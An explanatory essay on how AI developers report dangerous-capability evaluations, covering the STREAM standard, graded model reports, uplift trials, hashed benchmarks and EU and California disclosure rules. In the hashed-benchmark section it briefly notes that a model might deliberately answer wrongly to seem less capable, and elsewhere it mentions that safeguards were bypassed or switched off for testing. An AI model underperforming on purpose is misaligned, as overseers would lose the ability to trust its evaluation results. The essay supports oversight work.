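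*An Odd Measure of Risk* (Holcomb et al., 2001) examined 151 studies that used odds ratios in two journals of obstetrics and gynaecology. In 39 of them (26%), the authors interpreted an odds ratio as a risk ratio without justifying it. Holcomb's team could estimate the true risk ratio for 107 of the studies, and in 47 of these (44%) it differed from the odds ratio by more than 20%. The gap is smaller for the odds ratio of 4.16, which exceeds the risk ratio by about 16% at a starting rate of 5%.

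Exaggeration in the news often starts before a journalist is involved. In *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for instance by applying a result from animals to humans.

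| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans inferred from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last row is the closest parallel to treating a written test as a measure of laboratory skill, because in both cases the writer replaces what researchers could measure with what readers care about. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Everyone who describes certain findings may be tempted to exaggerate them. But the gap between 86% and 10% is large, and it is consistent with the fact that some of the errors about AI began in the researchers' own summaries.

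These rates may not carry over to AI. Errors could be more common in model reports, because an AI developer can publish one without the editors and outside reviewers that medical journals use. But model reports have a small and argumentative readership. Critics soon noticed that Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities rested on 198 reviews, and the public seldom scrutinizes a medical abstract that closely.

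The medical samples are also old. All the articles and press releases appeared between 1998 and 2011, before software began to write news summaries, so they can't show whether such software makes more or fewer mistakes than a hurried journalist. The researchers in the three studies also had no reason to count errors like the one in the TIME headline, which left out the condition attached to a forecast.

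The researchers counted what people wrote, which may differ from what readers understood. Some readers who see only a ratio will look up the rates, and others will misunderstand an article that contains no errors. To find out how often people misunderstand AI figures, researchers could randomly assign them to read either the five-times headline or a sentence with both percentages and the condition, then ask each group how likely a human-caused epidemic is this year. Sumner's method would also work with model reports, because developers usually announce a new model with a blog post, which researchers could compare with the full report and the next day's news.

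## What should accompany a number, and how can it be checked without the methods?

Shortening a result does less damage when readers can find the missing context in the original publication, but model reports often leave that context out. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and cited checklists from other fields, such as CONSORT for clinical trials, as precedents.

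### What STREAM asks for

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Three cover the threat the test is relevant to, nine cover how the testers built and marked it, and three cover elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other techniques they used to get the model's best performance. Three more cover the model's results, five cover the baseline and five cover interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives (tests marked by people have different ones from tests marked by software), so usually only about 20 apply to any one test.

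A report gets half a point for a criterion if it gives the minimum information, one point if it also gives all or most of the further details, and zero otherwise. The information has to be in the model report, so a developer that uses the VCT without printing the virologists' scores gets no credit for the scores in SecureBio's paper. The table shows the criteria that matter most for a headline number, with three of them combined in the row on the human baseline.

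| What readers need | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Type of attacker, type of weapon and ability of concern | Why the test measures that ability, and its main limits |
| Score ranges | Whether the test could show that the ability is present or absent | The ranges, the reason for them, and whether the testers set them beforehand |
| Number of questions | How many the model answered | For a shortened test, the original number and how the testers chose the subset |
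| Human baseline | People's number, qualifications, scores, time limit and tools | Recruitment, margin of error, incentives, and differences from the model's test |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of test runs as well |
| Elicitation | A list of the methods | Detailed descriptions, with limits on computing time |
| Example | One question and answer, with sensitive parts removed | Whether the question is typical of the test |

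The score ranges probably help readers most in judging what a number is evidence of. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test on which a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has it, because answering the questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory.

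A calculation with made-up figures shows why such a test is better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having the ability. It would score below 60% only 2% of the time if it had the ability, and half the time if it didn't. After a score below 60%, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to about 4%. After a higher score, it rises only to about 66%.

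Developers should set the danger threshold before they see the results, because a developer that has seen a score of 62% could decide that the danger starts at 65%. Another criterion is that the developer state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Developers should also predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, and state how long their staff had to consider the results before release.

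A perfect STREAM grade doesn't mean that the test was good or that the model is safe, because a developer could earn one by describing a badly flawed test in full detail. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because outsiders could then see the flaws.

### What three real reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three came out before STREAM, so the developers hadn't been trying to meet it.

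Even so, the best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the one in the Gemini report. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. No developer printed an example question, described its elicitation in full or stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk level.

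Google gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline without the intervals. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with a professional. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison gave Gemini an advantage, because the virologists had taken a harder version of the test.

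The o3 report shows how a missing explanation can make a score misleading. OpenAI used an early version of the VCT in which the model picked a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the difference. OpenAI did state the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but few readers would have guessed that the format could hide a difference between the models.

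Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan and reason. Reed and colleagues, like the Frontier Model Forum, recommend publishing one redacted question, which would reveal very little of a private test.

The graders helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their grades. They settled their own disagreements by discussion or majority vote and invited the companies to object. Three unusually detailed reports can't represent the industry, and the graders' impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

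STREAM's current version doesn't cover computer intrusion, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. Similar details are useful for intrusion evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that one developer's system card described 23 private hacking challenges, simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and the tools available to the model. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* describes a proposed format for reporting evaluations that also shows what the developer didn't disclose, and treats a missing detail as "a claim deliberately not made" instead of an error.

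### Two claims with their context

The claim that o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" could appear in a public summary like this:

In April 2025, SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of a group of virologists on written questions about failed laboratory experiments. The model got 43.8% of 322 questions fully right, with a margin of error of about five points. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, working alone with internet access. Each had at least a year of graduate research experience. The test did not measure whether a beginner could carry out the model's advice.

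A would-be attacker learns nothing from this summary about any organism or technique. It omits the number of virologists, which SecureBio could add in a word or two, and its margin of error covers only the choice of questions. It keeps the 94% because most readers will find a rank easier to picture than a score. The third sentence shows that "expert" can include a doctoral student.

The Active Site trial needs a little more space:

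In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt harmless laboratory tasks modelled on stages of making a virus. All had internet access, and a random half also had leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with models (5%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (7%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out models more than doubling a beginner's chances of finishing, or greatly reducing them. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, though chance could explain this. The trial did not test trained scientists or later models.

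This version leaves out the estimate that models made novices 1.42 times as successful on a typical task, because the researchers hadn't planned that analysis and readers would also need its wide range. It mentions the separate tasks because the main result alone might suggest that models were useless. It also leaves out that the companies had switched off their safety classifiers, which someone judging the public versions of these models would need to know.

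The full report of a trial should contain much more. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift trials and drew up provisional advice for reporting them. Researchers should explain whom they counted as a novice, how they recruited participants, what AI training they gave them, and which models participants used, with which safeguards.

Researchers should also disclose how they kept the groups separate. Someone in the internet-only group could use a chatbot at home, which would make the measured uplift too small. In a shared laboratory, one person's contaminated equipment can ruin another's samples. Many of the interviewees doubted that planning an attack on paper is a realistic substitute for practical work, so researchers should always state in a trial's summary whether people did the task or only wrote about it.

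### Is there room for this in a headline?

The summaries are about 80 and 110 words long, while "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" is five. One objection to summaries this long is that people notice and remember the number because it is short. A warning that needs a paragraph of explanation may reach only those who were already paying attention. Long lists of caveats can also help a company that wants a worrying result to look inconclusive.

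In Budescu's experiment with climate forecasts, ranges printed in the sentences helped readers more than definitions they could look up. If people read AI figures the same way, the most important context has to be in the same sentence as the number, even though the usual advice is to keep the headline short and put the context in a linked document.

That sentence has room for one or two qualifications. The most useful ones specify what kind of thing the testers measured, because readers may otherwise mistake a written test for laboratory work. "AI outscored 94% of virologists on a written troubleshooting test" prevents that misreading, the most serious one, in ten words. For the trial, "AI gave beginners no clear advantage in a small laboratory trial" helps keep readers from taking the result as proof that models don't help.

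The objection is stronger for ratios and forecasts, where an honest headline may need two rates and a condition, but it hardly applies to STREAM as a whole. Most of the 28 criteria are for specialists who want to check a result and will read the report, so developers can supply the full context there without lengthening the headline. McCaslin and colleagues say a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria, and they offer a three-page template.

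### How to check a test that has to stay secret

Readers can use a detailed report to judge a test only if the details are true, and some details are too dangerous to publish. STREAM therefore lets a developer leave out sensitive material if it gives that material to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes an attestation from that party in the model report. STREAM then credits the developer as if it had published the details. For example, an institute could confirm that the elicitation followed best practice without revealing how the developer bypassed the model's safeguards.

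An attestation shows that someone outside the company has seen particular material and signed a statement about it. "We read the test and agree that it measures the stated ability" confirms much more than "we received the full test". An attestation can't prove that the company handed over everything, or that the reviewers had the time and skill to find mistakes. Readers still have to trust someone, but an institute that doesn't sell the model has less reason to mislead them.

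Reviewing documents may not expose a dishonest test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. An outsider who read only the results could have found them complete and consistent. Evaluators with direct access to a model can run their own tests, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview and SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. Such tests show that the model they received got the published score under their conditions.

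Evaluators with direct access may still test a different model from the one the public gets, or fail to find its best performance. Developers decide who gets access and for how long, and outside evaluators have sometimes had only days before a release. Access can also come with conditions on publication. OpenAI, for example, had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A published score from an outside evaluator should therefore come with a description of the evaluator's access and who could veto the text.

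#### Benchmarks with hashed answers

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a way for anyone to run a sensitive test without seeing the answers. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Websites use such functions to check passwords without storing them.

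To make a hashed benchmark, several experts write questions with short answers and hash each answer together with its question. They send the questions and hashes to an auditor, who asks each expert to answer the others' questions. The experts hash these answers too, or leave a blank where they don't know. The auditor, who never sees the unhashed answers, discards questions that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree, then publishes the rest with the hashed answers. Anyone can then put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches.

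Outsiders who have access to the model can confirm a score this way. But the method works only for answers with one exact wording, such as the standard name of a chemical, because even a different spelling would count as wrong. The questions are also public, so a hostile reader could learn from them what to ask.

An attacker can also guess an answer, hash it and look for a match. Bricman proposes slowing this down with a hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of a consumer processor. At that speed, trying both answers to a yes-or-no question would take two minutes, and trying 10,000 chemical names would take about a week, or under two hours on 100 cores.

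This rules out the VCT in its present form. A question with four statements has 16 possible sets of answers, so an attacker could find the right one in at most 16 minutes. Even ten statements give only 1,024 possible sets, which would take about 17 hours to try. The attacker could speed up the search by having a language model rank the answers by likelihood. Bricman replies that a hashed benchmark only has to make finding the answers this way harder than learning them some other way.

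A match also shows only that a model gave the answer the experts agreed on, and that answer could be wrong. A model might deliberately give wrong answers to seem less capable. Bricman states that his method can't ensure honesty, so it complements behavioral testing but can't replace it.

#### Commitments to undisclosed findings

Hashes can also show that a document hasn't changed since an earlier date. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's vulnerabilities in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. Tom's Hardware complained that outsiders could hardly gauge the importance of flaws they couldn't see. To hold itself accountable, Anthropic published hashes of documents about some of the flaws. It promised to release each document once the disclosure process was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the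 flaw to those responsible for the software.

If a revealed document produces the published hash, readers know that it is the document Anthropic hashed and that nobody rewrote it to fit later events. Before readers can see the document, the hash proves almost nothing about the flaw, because any text would produce a similar-looking string. Even a revealed document may exaggerate how serious a flaw is.

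By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had a public ledger of 7,349 hashes, each for a finding it had reported or planned to report. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery, and after the disclosure period it names the project and the type of flaw. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays in the ledger with a note. If hashes could be removed, a company could publish them for thousands of doubtful findings, reveal the good ones and delete the rest.

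The dates are less reliable than the hashes. They come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who saved a copy of the page can prove that a hash existed at that time, but not that Anthropic had found the flaw by the date shown. A hash also can't show that a flaw is real, so Anthropic still needs the outside security firms that review its findings.

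Commitments suit software flaws because the details usually become safer to publish once users have installed a patch, but a dangerous biological method may never become safe to publish. A biology tester could still reveal the document to a government institute, though the public would then be relying on an attestation again.

Biology testers could make better use of commitments by applying them to the rules they set in advance. A developer could hash the score ranges that would count as dangerous, publish the hash before testing and reveal the ranges with the results. It would have to add random text before hashing, because otherwise anyone could quickly work out the ranges by trying every likely percentage. It would also have to publish only one hash, because with several it could choose afterwards to reveal the most convenient ranges.

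### What the law makes developers publish

STREAM is voluntary, but developers also have legal reasons to report their evaluations. The main document in the European Union is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website about the law, explains that companies may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, which gives those companies less paperwork and more legal certainty. The European Commission notes that the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the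 most advanced models.

Under that chapter, a company sends a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The Code's requirements, published on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, overlap with much of STREAM. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to the largest risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human baselines. It must also describe the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had. The company may redact this report only where national security laws require it.

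The Code requires the report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This makes it harder to pick flattering examples than under STREAM, which requires only one example and lets the developer choose it. But five samples reveal little about rare behaviour. If one answer in a hundred were dangerous, five random samples would include none of the dangerous answers about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and about 300 would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

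The public gets much less. Companies that follow the Code commit to publishing summarised versions of their Model Reports "as necessary". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the Code as requiring these summaries to include "high-level descriptions of the systemic risk assessment results" and of the safeguards. Companies may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. These commitments bind the companies, not the AI Office, so readers of a summary may not learn whether the officials who saw the full report found it convincing.

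California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. In it, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

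California's rule on redactions helps readers tell a withheld result from a test that nobody ran. But neither the Code nor SB 53 requires the public summary to include a score, a human baseline or a margin of error. A developer could probably comply with either using a category label and a paragraph of explanation.
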